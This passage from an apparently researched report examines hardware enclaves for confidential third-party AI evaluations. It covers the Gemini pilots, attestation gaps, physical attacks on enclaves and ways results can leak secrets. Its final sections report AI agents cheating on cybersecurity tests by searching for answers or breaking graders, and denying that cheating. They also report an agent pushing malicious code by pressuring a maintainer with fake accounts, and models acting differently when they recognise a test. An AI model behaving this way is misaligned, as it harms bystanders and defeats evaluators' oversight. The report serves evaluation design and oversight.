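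McCann-Sayles and Verma report a slowdown from confidential mode of 33 to 38% with this tool, compared with 5 to 7% for ordinary use. The difference comes from how the main processor controls the GPU. The GPU carries out hundreds of operations to produce one token, and the processor normally has to send an instruction for each. The serving program vLLM avoids most of this traffic by recording the sequence once. The processor then sends a single instruction for each token, and the GPU replays the recording.

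A replay skips the code that vllm-lens uses to copy the activations, so the tool turns the recording off and the processor goes back to sending every instruction separately. Confidential mode makes this much slower, because the two chips have to encrypt every extra instruction.

McCann-Sayles and Verma tested this explanation by turning off the recording without using vllm-lens. The times in their table appear to come from another, unnamed model, with GLM-5.1's slowdown added for two of the three configurations.

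| How the model ran | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on | Slowdown | Slowdown for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the recording | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Without the recording | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | Not given |
| Without the recording, with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

Turning off the recording raised the slowdown from 11.1% to 33.1%, and also using vllm-lens added only about five percentage points. GLM-5.1 was 33.4% slower with the tool. The 38% at the top of the published range seems to be the other model's slowdown.

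These percentages compare a run with confidential mode on to the same run with it off, so they leave out most of the time that looking inside the model adds. For the unnamed model, using vllm-lens made a run about 3.5 times as long even without confidential mode (1.567 ÷ 0.445). Confidential mode brought this to about 4.9 times (2.168 ÷ 0.445). Most of the extra time therefore comes from how the tool works, which programmers could improve. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning off the recording only for the layers the evaluator wants to examine.

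The test also showed that an enclave can now run a very large model on several GPUs, overcoming one of the main limits in 2025. Pour Demain also demonstrated controls on who could use the system and what data could leave it. But GLM-5.1's weights are public, so any information that leaked from the enclave would have done no harm. The test therefore did not show that a company can safely let outsiders examine a secret model this way. Activations can reveal a good deal about a model, so a company would want strict limits on how much an evaluator could take away.

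*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes a similar arrangement, in which evaluators receive selected information about a model's internals but not its weights. According to the paper, the confidential hardware is ready for use, but the software for selecting and releasing that information still needs to be built and tested.

### The first test with real secrets

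In July and August 2026, Google DeepMind let two outside organisations test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a closed model, with questions that Google could not see. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the pilots on 27 August. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that both sides had confidential material to protect, unlike in 2024, when the model and the questions were public.

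Companies usually promise evaluators that they will not record test questions or use them for training. Isaac and colleagues write that such promises have "long kept external test prompts confidential". Trask and colleagues, whose technical report covers the same pilots, point out that questions could still enter the training data by accident. They cite a study that, by their reading, found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. Another study they cite found that such leaks raise test scores, and raise them more in larger models.

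Evaluators could avoid the problem by running the model on their own computers, but Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's weights in order to keep a benchmark secret.

In the first pilot, AVERI used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. MLCommons says the benchmark has more than 24,000 prompts in twelve hazard categories. AVERI chose its prompts from a reserve that no model had ever processed. They covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The suppliers had written them under strict confidentiality agreements, and MLCommons had not shared them widely even within the working groups that develop the benchmark.

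The enclave was a single virtual machine in Google's cloud, with an Intel processor and one 80-gigabyte H100 GPU. Google loaded its weights and its usual software for running Gemini. Both sides used PySyft to submit and approve the code. Google didn't allow inspection of some of its code, and its services also checked the enclave's attestation, so AVERI had to trust the company more than the design was meant to require.

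AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the model's answers, which its staff graded. Google saw neither the prompts nor the answers, according to OpenMined, and AVERI never saw the weights. In the example of the government institute, only a count of dangerous answers leaves the enclave, but AVERI apparently received the answers themselves. This posed little extra risk to Google, since its customers can also read Gemini's answers, and it allowed people to judge difficult cases. But the hardware can attest only to what happens inside the enclave, so anyone who relies on the grades has to trust AVERI's staff.

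Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran the second pilot, using its own private prompts to test whether users could get Gemini to produce content harmful in Singapore in particular. The partners have published much less about this pilot than about AVERI's.

Trask and colleagues have not published a safety score from either pilot. AVERI gave Google a confidential report with written findings and a small amount of numerical data, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Trask and colleagues do not state how many prompts AVERI used or how long the test took. They put the enclave's overhead at under 5%, based on measurements Nvidia published in 2023, and report no overhead measurements from the pilots.

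The pilots show that two organisations were willing to put real secrets into the same enclave and could complete an evaluation there. Outsiders learned almost nothing about how safe Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is. They also have to rely mainly on the participants for information about the method, and half of the technical report's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation. MINT Research reports that AVERI's director, Miles Brundage, said the institute took no payment for the work. AVERI refuses money from leading AI companies but accepts free use of their models, including Google DeepMind's.

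### No trial has combined secrecy with size

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was far from Google's strongest model, although Google and OpenMined call it "frontier-class." Google described it as the fastest and cheapest model in the Gemini 2.5 family when it became generally available in July 2025. It was a year old when AVERI tested it, and small enough to run on one GPU.

GLM-5.1 was much larger, but its weights were public. No published trial has yet put a developer's strongest secret model into an enclave with somebody else's secret test, or let an evaluator use an enclave to study the internals of a closed model.

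The size of model an enclave can run depends partly on its memory. If each weight takes up one byte, GLM-5.1 needs about 744 gigabytes. Eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes in total, which leaves room for the data the model produces as it runs. A model with two trillion weights would need 2,000 gigabytes and would not fit. Trask and colleagues write that the leading models are growing beyond trillions of weights, so evaluators will need enclaves that span several machines.

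None of the trials used such a cluster, and the existing overhead figures may not apply to one. In the GLM-5.1 results, overhead rose quickly when encrypted messages had to pass back and forth more often, and a cluster adds more traffic between machines. Trask and colleagues warned in 2024 that the timing of messages between GPUs might reveal secrets about a model. They also noted that the parties would have to agree on how to share the computing bill.

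### Getting two organisations to agree

Trask and colleagues see agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, and the evidence for this is thin but fairly persuasive. The only published timing comes from the 28-minute call in 2024, which involved no real secrets, and the Gemini partners have not disclosed how many hours their lawyers and engineers spent. But a slowdown of 5% or even 38% adds minutes or hours to most tests, while an agreement between two organisations can easily take weeks.

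Engineering also takes time. In OpenMined's experience, partners need to connect their systems without opening new holes in a firewall, and they may update their software at different times. Better software could solve some of these problems once for everyone, but each company would still have to adapt its own models.

If most of the effort goes into the first agreement, later evaluations should be quicker, because the same company could reuse approved software and contracts and its staff would only need to review what had changed. The Gemini pilots were a good chance to test this, since Singapore's institute used the same model and much the same system shortly after AVERI. Without timings for either pilot, nobody outside the project can tell whether the second went faster.

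Few organisations have reached even a first agreement. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an "implementation gap" between the secure systems auditors could have and those they use. Beers and Toner think lawmakers may have to help close it. In the trials they describe, the company could refuse any question a researcher proposed, and a company with something to hide has little reason to take part.

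The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has begun to work on shared methods. It signed a research agreement with OpenMined on 27 March 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). The centre plans to use PySyft for evaluations in which the model, data or benchmark must stay confidential, and to use what it learns to develop voluntary standards. A common procedure could spare companies and evaluators from negotiating every detail themselves, though the announcement gives no timetable and does not name a model to be tested.

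The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. With Scale AI, it has developed a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could help with either legitimate research or weapons. The technology could be used for this test, because Scale keeps the test data private so that AI models cannot learn it in advance.

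## How far can an enclave's guarantees be relied on?

Trask and colleagues count on the cloud company and the chip maker having too little reason to collude. But in the Gemini pilots, Google was both the cloud company and the developer under test, so AVERI had to trust it in several roles.

| What the evaluator relies on | What could go wrong | Who was responsible in the Gemini pilots |
|---|---|---|
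| The chip makers' signing keys | A leaked or misused key could make a fake enclave look genuine | Intel and Nvidia |
| Closed firmware in the chips | A flaw could expose the memory, and outsiders cannot rebuild the firmware to check it | Intel and Nvidia |
| The service that verifies the attestation | It could approve the wrong software | Google |
| The software inside the enclave | It could copy the questions or alter the answers | Google and OpenMined |
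| Physical security of the server | Someone could tamper with the hardware | Google |

### Three departures in the Gemini pilots

AVERI could not inspect all the Gemini code that handled its prompts because some functions were still proprietary. No tool could confirm that these hidden functions kept the prompts inside the enclave.

The pilots also lacked fully reproducible builds. The enclave's operating system, from Google's Confidential Space product, has open source code and public expected hashes, and outsiders have validated its build process. But each build needs private signing keys, so nobody without those keys can produce an identical file. AVERI could therefore read the source code but could not prove for itself that the enclave was running it.

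Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report, which Trask and colleagues concede "increases the trust placed in it".

These gaps are more serious together. A properly restricted operating system could stop hidden code from sending prompts out, and an independent check of the attestation should reveal whether someone had weakened the operating system. But in the pilots, Google supplied the hidden code, built the operating system and ran the verification service, so none of these safeguards was fully independent of the others.

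OpenMined stated that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses. This is true if Google's software and services worked as described. Nothing published suggests that they didn't, but AVERI could not verify this without relying on Google. It would be more exact to say that Google could not see the prompts unless it subverted its own system or its unseen code had a serious fault.

Two of the three gaps look fixable with existing hardware. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes a private chat service built on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100, the same kind of equipment the pilots used. Users can rebuild its software from source, and a verifier separate from the operator signs the attestation. The system adds less than 10% to the GPU's computing time for each request. However, the prototype ran Llama-3 8B, an open-weight model, on open-source software, so it never had to handle a company's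 secret inference code.

### What outside reviewers found

Two large companies already use enclaves to process users' private data, and security firms have reviewed both systems. WhatsApp's system lets an AI model summarise encrypted messages without, in principle, letting WhatsApp's owner, Meta, read them. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* reports 28 issues, eight of them high-severity.

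Several flaws in WhatsApp's system would have let an attacker read messages while the attestation still looked valid. The system loaded some of its settings after the chip had measured the software, so a malicious employee could have used them to add code that would not show up in any hash. The measurements also left out data describing the server's hardware, which a dishonest host could have used to access protected memory. WhatsApp's app relied on the firmware's own record of its security updates when it should have checked AMD's signed certificate. The attestation also included no fresh random number from the user, so someone who broke into one enclave once could have reused its report indefinitely.

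Before launch, Meta fixed 16 of the issues and partly fixed four. It left the other eight, all low-severity or informational, unfixed and gave a reason for each. Trail of Bits concluded that enclaves can protect private data if they are built with great care, and that the faults came from how this system was built, not from the idea of using enclaves. It also expects other teams to make the same mistakes. An evaluator who sees a valid attestation therefore needs to know whether anyone has checked the software behind it for such faults.

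A more recent problem affects the link between an attestation and the encrypted connection to the enclave. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of making this link in attested TLS, a widely discussed protocol, and none prevented an attacker from diverting the connection. The user checks a genuine enclave but sends the data to a compromised machine, because the protocol establishes which software is running but not which server the user has reached. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), the affected systems include WhatsApp's. An evaluation system that used the same protocol could send secret questions to the wrong machine despite a valid attestation.

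Google's Private AI Compute, which processes data from users' phones, did better in its security review. Ten consultants from the security firm NCC Group spent 100 person-days reviewing it in 2025. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) lists among the most notable findings ways to overload parts of the system and a way to identify users from the timing of their requests, which the reviewers considered hard to exploit. Google said it was working on fixes for the overload problems and that traffic from many users already makes the timing attack difficult.

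The review did not cover the AMD-based enclave platform that the service runs on, or the phone apps that use the service. The consultants had no direct access, so to check that crashes did not expose private data, they had to watch Google staff demonstrate a crash over a shared screen. They also could not confirm Google's statement that only three programs handle raw user data.

Even so, Anderson and colleagues concluded that the system gives users strong protection against a rogue employee. It cannot protect them if Google, "as a whole organization", decides to expose their data. Google designs the chips that run the model, and a central Google service determines which enclaves the others should trust. The reviewers considered this unavoidable and knew of no commercially reasonable safeguard that Google had omitted.

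Protection from rogue employees may be enough for a phone user, but an evaluator also needs protection from the organisation as a whole, which has an interest in the test result. The Gemini pilots were better in one respect, because they used chips from Intel and Nvidia instead of Google's own. *OpenPcc* argues more generally that whoever runs a service should not also vouch for it.

### Physical attacks on enclave memory

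In 2025, researchers published three attacks that used physical access to the server to break enclave protections. According to Intel, Battering RAM let researchers read and change memory that Intel's older SGX enclaves should have protected. WireTap defeated SGX's attestation by extracting the key that signs it. The equipment for WireTap cost less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*.

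TEE.fail, an attack published that October, extracted secret keys from Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the newer enclaves that can hold a language model. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers could also undermine Nvidia's confidential mode, so that an AI program could run without protection. A newer attack called DDRop needs software control of the server as well as brief physical access. On Intel TDX, the processor technology used in the Gemini pilots, it gave researchers full control of a protected virtual machine and let them forge attestations. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the hardware cost under $200 and that the effect on AMD's chips was more limited.

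The manufacturers replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that these attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations. Intel pointed out that some newer processors have a feature that helps against Battering RAM. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers behind that attack confirmed that software or firmware updates cannot fix it. Manufacturers sometimes do more than they promised. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 for a different flaw that also required physical access.

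A stolen signing key does more damage than a single breach of memory. Whoever holds it could sign a report for software running on another machine without an enclave, and the signature would look genuine. An evaluator can reduce this risk by accepting only chips known to be in a secure building. Intel suggests that owners identify their own machines during attestation, and Meta restricted which processors WhatsApp's system would trust after Trail of Bits raised the problem.

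### When the developer runs the data centre

Chip makers can reasonably exclude physical attacks from their guarantees if the main danger is a hacker or another customer of the same cloud. Large cloud companies guard their buildings, so a stranger would have trouble reaching the right server. But if the developer under test owns the building, its staff can open the server whenever they like. Knowing the chip's exact location doesn't help an evaluator who is worried about those staff.

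In such a case, the developer may not need the chip maker's help to cheat. With an attack like TEE.fail or DDRop, it could try to read the questions or forge a report that the agreed test had run. Trask and colleagues' argument that a cloud company and a chip maker would have to collude therefore doesn't apply to a determined developer with physical access. There is no evidence that Google did this, and it would have risked a scandal over a test of one of its smaller models.

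A host can also compromise an enclave without tampering with the hardware. Researchers at ETH Zurich found a flaw in AMD's SEV-SNP that let a dishonest host read and change an enclave's memory and forge its attestation using software alone. They told AMD in August 2025 and published the flaw, called Fabricked, in April 2026. AMD has issued firmware updates, according to Tom's Hardware (*Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*). The pilots used an Intel processor, so this flaw did not affect them. But it shows that an evaluator can accept an attestation and learn months later that it came from a vulnerable chip. The evaluator can then repeat the test on a repaired system, but cannot make any leaked questions secret again.

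If the evaluator hosts the enclave instead, the risk shifts to the developer, whose weights would sit in a building where somebody else could attack the memory. The weights of a leading model are worth far more than most sets of questions. Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) describes enclaves as one part of a security system for weights. It cites a RAND report that strongly recommends them for the two highest of its five security levels, which are meant to resist attackers as capable as nation-states. A developer who follows that advice will also want guards and access controls around the server.

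Hosting the machine in an independent data centre acceptable to both sides would be a better compromise. Neither the developer nor the evaluator would have routine access to it, and they could agree on seals, cameras and inspections. Both would have to trust the operator, so the arrangement would work best if the operator had no stake in the result and a lot to lose from a breach.

### How much a permitted result can reveal

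Even a perfectly secure enclave can leak secrets through results that both parties have approved. How much can leak depends first on the size of the result. A whole-number score from 0 to 1,000 has 1,001 possible values, so it can reveal at most about 10 bits of information (log₂ 1,001 ≈ 9.97). Activations are far larger. A layer that produces 8,192 numbers per token, each stored in 16 bits, generates 16 kilobytes of activations per token.

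Suppose the institute asks 1,000 questions and the model answers each in 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. The limits for different kinds of result would be roughly as follows.

| Permitted result | Most information it can carry |
|---|---|
| One total score | 10 bits |
| Pass or fail for each question | 125 bytes |
| The full answers | 415 kilobytes |
| Activations from one layer, for the answers only | 3.3 gigabytes |
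| Activations from 80 such layers | 262 gigabytes |

For comparison, 70 billion weights stored at 16 bits each take up 140 gigabytes. Activations are not a copy of the weights and contain a lot of repetition, so a genuine set would reveal much less than its size suggests. But an evaluator could hide code that fills the space reserved for activations with pieces of the weights. At 3.3 gigabytes per run, this code could copy out all 140 gigabytes in 43 runs, though it would need about 112 billion runs if each returned only a score.

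Ten bits can still matter when the secret is small, because they are enough to answer ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether the model has a particular design feature. Hidden grading code could encode the answers in the last few digits of a score. The parties can reduce this leak by rounding the score. If the enclave reports only whether the model passed, it reveals at most one bit.

Evaluators who need deeper access should therefore do most of their analysis inside the enclave. For example, a researcher could run a probe, a small program that looks for a chosen pattern in the activations, and take away only a yes or no for each question, which comes to 125 bytes instead of 3.3 gigabytes. A fixed cap on the size of the result works whatever the hidden code does, provided the parties also limit the number of runs. But the cap slows exploratory research, because a researcher who sees something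 unexpected in the result may need approval to look again.

Activations can also put the institute's secrets at risk. *OpenPcc* cites research showing that the activations a model caches while it writes an answer are enough to reconstruct the user's prompt. An enclave should erase them after each request, and a developer should not receive them in a report on the test.

Some information can escape an enclave without being in the result. Anderson and colleagues noticed that Google's system did not disguise the length of encrypted messages, which they considered a minor leak that is rarely useful alone. In a safety test, however, a refusal is often much shorter than a dangerous answer, so a host who watched the encrypted traffic might be able to estimate how many questions the model refused. The enclave could prevent this by padding every answer to the same length or by sending all the answers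 together at the end.

Error messages may also leak private data. The NCC Group consultants found that a tool for investigating crashes gave staff access to the programs' error output, including any private data written there. Google responded that its software removes such data automatically. An evaluation enclave needs a similar safeguard, because a program that fails during a test may print the question it was processing.

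A host can sometimes also learn from how a program uses memory, even when it cannot read the contents. AMD's *TDXRay* discusses a study that traced these patterns on Intel TDX. AMD treats such leaks as a known problem that its own enclaves do not promise to prevent. It advises programmers to write software whose behaviour does not depend on secret data.

### Compared with contracts and promises

Evaluators usually have to choose between an imperfect enclave and a company's promise not to record or misuse their questions. A promise adds little expense, works with the company's normal service and lets evaluators test its largest models. A contract can also provide for damages if the company breaks its promise.

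An evaluator can seldom detect a breach. If the questions end up in the next model's training data, a higher score could look like real progress. This can happen without anyone acting dishonestly, for example if an engineer switches logging back on to investigate a fault or a copy of the prompts survives in a forgotten folder.

Enclaves are most useful against accidental disclosure, because ordinary logging tools outside the enclave record only encrypted data. Even in the Gemini pilots, despite their departures from the design, Google's staff would have had to do something unusual to read AVERI's prompts, unless the uninspected code happened to send them out.

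Defenders of enclaves can reasonably argue that making deliberate cheating harder is also very valuable. To cheat, a company would have to modify software, forge a report or tamper with a server, and it would probably need several employees to help and keep quiet. It would also struggle to pass off a hidden device or forged signature as a mistake.

How much this deters a company depends on what it could gain. The equipment for the published attacks costs almost nothing compared with the revenue from a leading model, so the expense alone would not stop a company. The risk of exposure might, particularly if the evaluator can inspect the server and review the software. The Gemini arrangement is clearly better than a promise for keeping a benchmark out of training data, but it would leave too much under the developer's control if a government used the result to decide whether a company could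 sell its most valuable model.

An evaluator can use an enclave and a contract together. The contract can cover what the hardware cannot, for example by forbidding physical tampering, requiring the company to report newly discovered flaws, and giving the evaluator the right to repeat the test after a repair.

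## Can an enclave evaluation tell outsiders what they need to know?

People who ask for transparency about an AI model may want different things. A government deciding whether a company may release a model wants a test score it can trust. A researcher wants to understand why the model behaves as it does, to help predict what it will do in untested situations. An insurer or regulator may care more about the company: what it trained the model on, which safeguards it has switched on, and what has already gone wrong. An enclave is very good at protecting a score and could help a lot with understanding the model, but it reveals almost nothing about the company.

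### Leaked questions

The case for enclaves rests largely on benchmark contamination, the leaking of test questions into training data. Trask and colleagues cite studies suggesting that contamination is common and makes models look more capable than they are. In a safety test, it can also make them look less dangerous. Suppose a model would give dangerous answers to 10% of the government institute's 500 questions, or 50. If 200 of the questions leaked and the company's safety training taught the model to refuse them, the count would fall to about 30 (10% of the other 300), even though the model would be just as dangerous on everything outside the leak.

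Most work on outside access has focused on protecting developers. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that evaluators need secrecy too. They define a privacy problem as a case where the evaluator needs information that the model's owner wants to keep private. The problem is mutual if the owner also needs information that the evaluator wants to keep private. The institute and the company have a mutual privacy problem whenever they use an ordinary API.

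Evaluators may also want to hide their marking scheme, since a developer who knew it could build a model that satisfies it and little else. Bucknall and colleagues mention a test that was limited by worries about leaks. Evaluators tested OpenAI's o3 model only on the "semi-private" version of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, because o3 ran on OpenAI's servers and using the fully private questions would have meant sending them there.

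An enclave could have let o3 take the private version, but it would have prevented only leaks during the evaluation. A new test can still overlap with the training data if its writers borrowed from textbooks or websites in that data. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of a unicorn that GPT-4 drew using TikZ, a set of typesetting commands for making diagrams. The drawing is less impressive given that a programmers' forum has a thread of animals drawn in TikZ, which GPT-4 may have seen in training. To find out whether a model is reasoning or remembering, an evaluator needs some access to the training data as well as a secret test.

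### Which kinds of access an enclave could provide

Even an uncontaminated score covers only the questions someone thought to ask. This limitation was a large part of Casper and colleagues' 2024 argument against black-box audits. Tlaie and Farrell compare such audits to doing biology without a microscope, and describe several ways to examine models more closely.

Evaluators can steer a model by adding chosen numbers to its activations while it runs, for instance to push it towards caution, and then measure how its answers change. They can also use gradients, which show how strongly each part of an input affects the output. If one odd phrase has an enormous effect, somebody may have planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. Evaluators can also fine-tune a model and compare its behaviour before and after.

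These methods are all calculations on the weights, so an enclave can in principle run them without giving the evaluator a copy. In 2025 Tlaie and Farrell considered enclaves the most promising way to keep the model private, but did not know whether enclaves could handle billions of weights. The GLM-5.1 trial has since shown that they can, at least for reading activations.

Charnock and colleagues sort the access evaluators might receive into three levels. AL1 includes the model's answers and basic information about it. AL2 adds some of the model's internal workings, and AL3 adds full access to the internals and much more of the company's material. The table shows where an enclave would help.

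| What an evaluator might ask for | Level | What an enclave could do |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from a version without safety training | AL1 | Run it, if the company supplies that version |
| The instructions and filters placed around the model | AL1 | Run them and record their hashes, but not show that customers get the same ones |
| The probability of each possible next word | AL2 | Calculate it and limit how much leaves |
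| Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data | AL2 | Run it, given enough memory |
| Activations, gradients and steering | AL3 | Run the analysis and release only the findings |
| A detailed account of the training data | AL3 | Search the files supplied, but not show that they are complete |
| Full reports of the company's own tests | AL3 | Hold copies, but not show that they are complete or honest |
| Rules on which employees can get at the model | AL3 | Nothing beyond storing the written rules |

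The limits lower in the table all arise because these tools cannot show that what the company submitted is accurate and complete. A hash can show that a document has not changed since the company submitted it, but the document may have been wrong from the start, and the company may have left out a more damaging one. A program inside an enclave could search a company's training data for the institute's questions without showing the data to anyone. If it found nothing, the institute would still have to trust that the company had loaded all the data.

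The obstacles to fine-tuning a model inside an enclave are more practical than fundamental. Training all of a model's weights takes several times as much memory as running it, and none of the trials described earlier attempted such training. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a May meeting on ways to verify claims about AI, notes that current enclaves are typically unsuitable for large-scale training.

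Charnock and colleagues think AI companies could offer AL2 today, since ordinary contracts and technical controls would manage most of the risk. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access to a closed model. Enclaves could matter most for white-box access, because companies have good reason to fear that activations and gradients would help somebody copy the model.

### Auditing a company

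*Frontier AI Auditing* aims more broadly to judge a whole company's safety practices. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, directs AVERI, the institute that later ran the first Gemini pilot, so the doubts it raises about testing a single model are unlikely to come from hostility to such tests. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Typical length | What auditors rely on | What they could still miss |
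|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Tests through an API, a few documents, the company's own statements | Any deliberate concealment, and abilities that are hard to draw out |
| AAL-2 | Months | Some internals, training and testing logs, past incidents, interviews with staff | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to every model, and authority to examine any decision | Tampering with the monitoring systems themselves |
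| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

*Frontier AI Auditing* very roughly estimates that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. The paper recommends AAL-1 for all leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

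An enclave evaluation fits awkwardly on this scale. As far as the published accounts show, AVERI received little beyond Gemini's answers, which is less than AAL-1 calls for. Yet the pilots used hardware attestation, which appears in the paper only at AAL-4, as a defence against companies determined to cheat. An enclave offers stronger evidence than an ordinary audit, but only about one calculation, whereas an audit covers far more of the company. A reader who sees "attested" on a safety report could easily assume that the evaluation covered as much as an audit would.

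Enclave evaluations are worth combining with conventional audits. An auditor who interviews the safety team and reads its incident reports will have better ideas about what to test, and can then run the test in an enclave without showing it to the team beforehand. But an enclave test cannot identify other people the auditor should interview, such as an engineer who resigned last month.

### Is the tested model the one people use?

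A score from an enclave evaluation applies only to the weights and configuration tested. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a company may have a commercial reason to swap versions, since the model that does best in an audit may not sell best. They suggest giving each version an identifier that reveals nothing else about it. A published hash can serve as this identifier if the company also proves, by one of the methods described earlier, that its service uses the same weights. According to the FAR.AI account, proving which version is running is feasible with current methods and commercially useful, because it would also alert a company if an insider tampered with its model.

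Matching the weights covers only part of the product. A commercial chatbot also has a system prompt (standing instructions added to every conversation), filters on inputs and outputs, tools such as web search, and sometimes a program that sends different requests to different models. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the term "configuration drift" for changes to these parts that make an audit out of date. For example, the institute might test a model with a strict filter on biology questions. If the company relaxed the filter a month later because it was blocking students, the weights and their hash would stay the same, but the number of dangerous answers would rise.

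The parties could include the filters and the system prompt in the hash, but then every small adjustment would require a new test. A better option for dangerous knowledge is to test the model with its safeguards off. The result is close to a worst case, and it stays valid when the company changes its filters. It would not cover new tools, though, since a model that can search the scientific literature or order chemicals may be more dangerous than the same model without those tools.

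Companies also run models they never sell. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor correctly finds that the flagship product is well controlled but misses a riskier system elsewhere in the company. An internal model may have fewer safeguards and more access to the company's computers than anything a customer can use. An enclave can attest only to a model somebody has put inside it, so outsiders would first have to know that the internal model exists.

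### Agents that need a network

Many of the most worrying abilities appear only when a model works as an agent, carrying out a long, multi-step task with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Evaluators often give agents a network where they can read websites, download software or attack other machines, but an enclave protects its secrets largely by restricting such connections.

An agent with an internet connection could reveal the test without help from the company. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave five leading models 475 runs each on cybersecurity tasks, and all five sometimes cheated. Rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. One common method was to search for the answer online. A model that did this with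 a secret question would send at least part of it to a search engine. If Google were the company under test, it could receive that part of the question through its own search engine.

The harm can also reach people outside the test. In July 2026, AISI discovered that models in its cybersecurity evaluations had acted against real people who had nothing to do with the tests. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that, in the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says this caused no real-world harm. Memory encryption would not have stopped it, because the agent was using a connection that its evaluators had allowed.

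The institute could instead build a simulated network inside the enclave, with copies of websites and dummy machines for the agent to attack. This would protect the questions, the weights and the public, but it would give both parties much more software to review, and the simulation might not be convincing. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that more capable models are better at noticing inconsistent replies from simulated tools, and may behave differently when they notice.

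Cheating makes a score hard to interpret, even if the questions stay secret. An agent that finds the answer by breaking into the grading software has not shown that it can do the intended task. Asking the agent afterwards is little help, because Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that models identified their own cheating and called it wrong less than half the time. AISI relies on people and an AI monitor to review what the agents did. If an enclave released only the number of tasks completed, the evaluator could not review the agents' actions and would count tasks completed by cheating as successes.

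The parties could let the evaluator read the transcripts, or run the monitor inside the enclave and release a separate count of suspicious runs. Either option would require them to approve a more detailed result than a single score. The single score that best protects both sides' secrets is therefore a poor choice for testing agents.

### A sound calculation on a weak test

An enclave runs a test as written, even if the test is badly designed. Suppose a model gives no dangerous answers to the institute's 500 questions. If the questions were a random sample of dangerous requests, the true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as about 0.6% (3 ÷ 500, at 95% confidence). At that rate, a million such requests would produce about 6,000 dangerous answers.

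The questions are not a random sample either. Someone trying to build a weapon would rephrase a refused request, split it into harmless-looking parts, or look for another way around the safeguards. A fixed list of questions tests these tactics only if its writers thought of them.

Keeping a test secret can make its flaws harder to notice. Researchers regularly find wrong answers and ambiguous wording in public benchmarks, but outsiders cannot check a benchmark that only the institute has read. The institute could show the questions to a few independent reviewers, or publish each set after retiring it. Publication would also let others rerun the questions on old models, although some questions about weapons would be too dangerous to release.

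### Models that recognise a test

An enclave hides the test from the company, but the model has to read it. A model may recognise an evaluation it has never seen because the situation is too neat, the data look artificial, or an obstacle seems designed to provoke a particular reaction. It may then behave differently than it would outside a test.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar real cases from its programming tool, Codex. Depending on the model, the reasoning stated that it was being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. All six models respected the warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

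The models' beliefs about what was being tested seem to explain much of this. Models that guessed correctly respected the warnings in 61.3% of runs, compared with only 22.8% for models that thought they had to resist malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for one of those instructions. The test cases and the real cases matched only roughly, so the size of the gap is uncertain. OpenAI adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. Such a score may therefore be more useful for ranking models than for predicting how often a model will misbehave.

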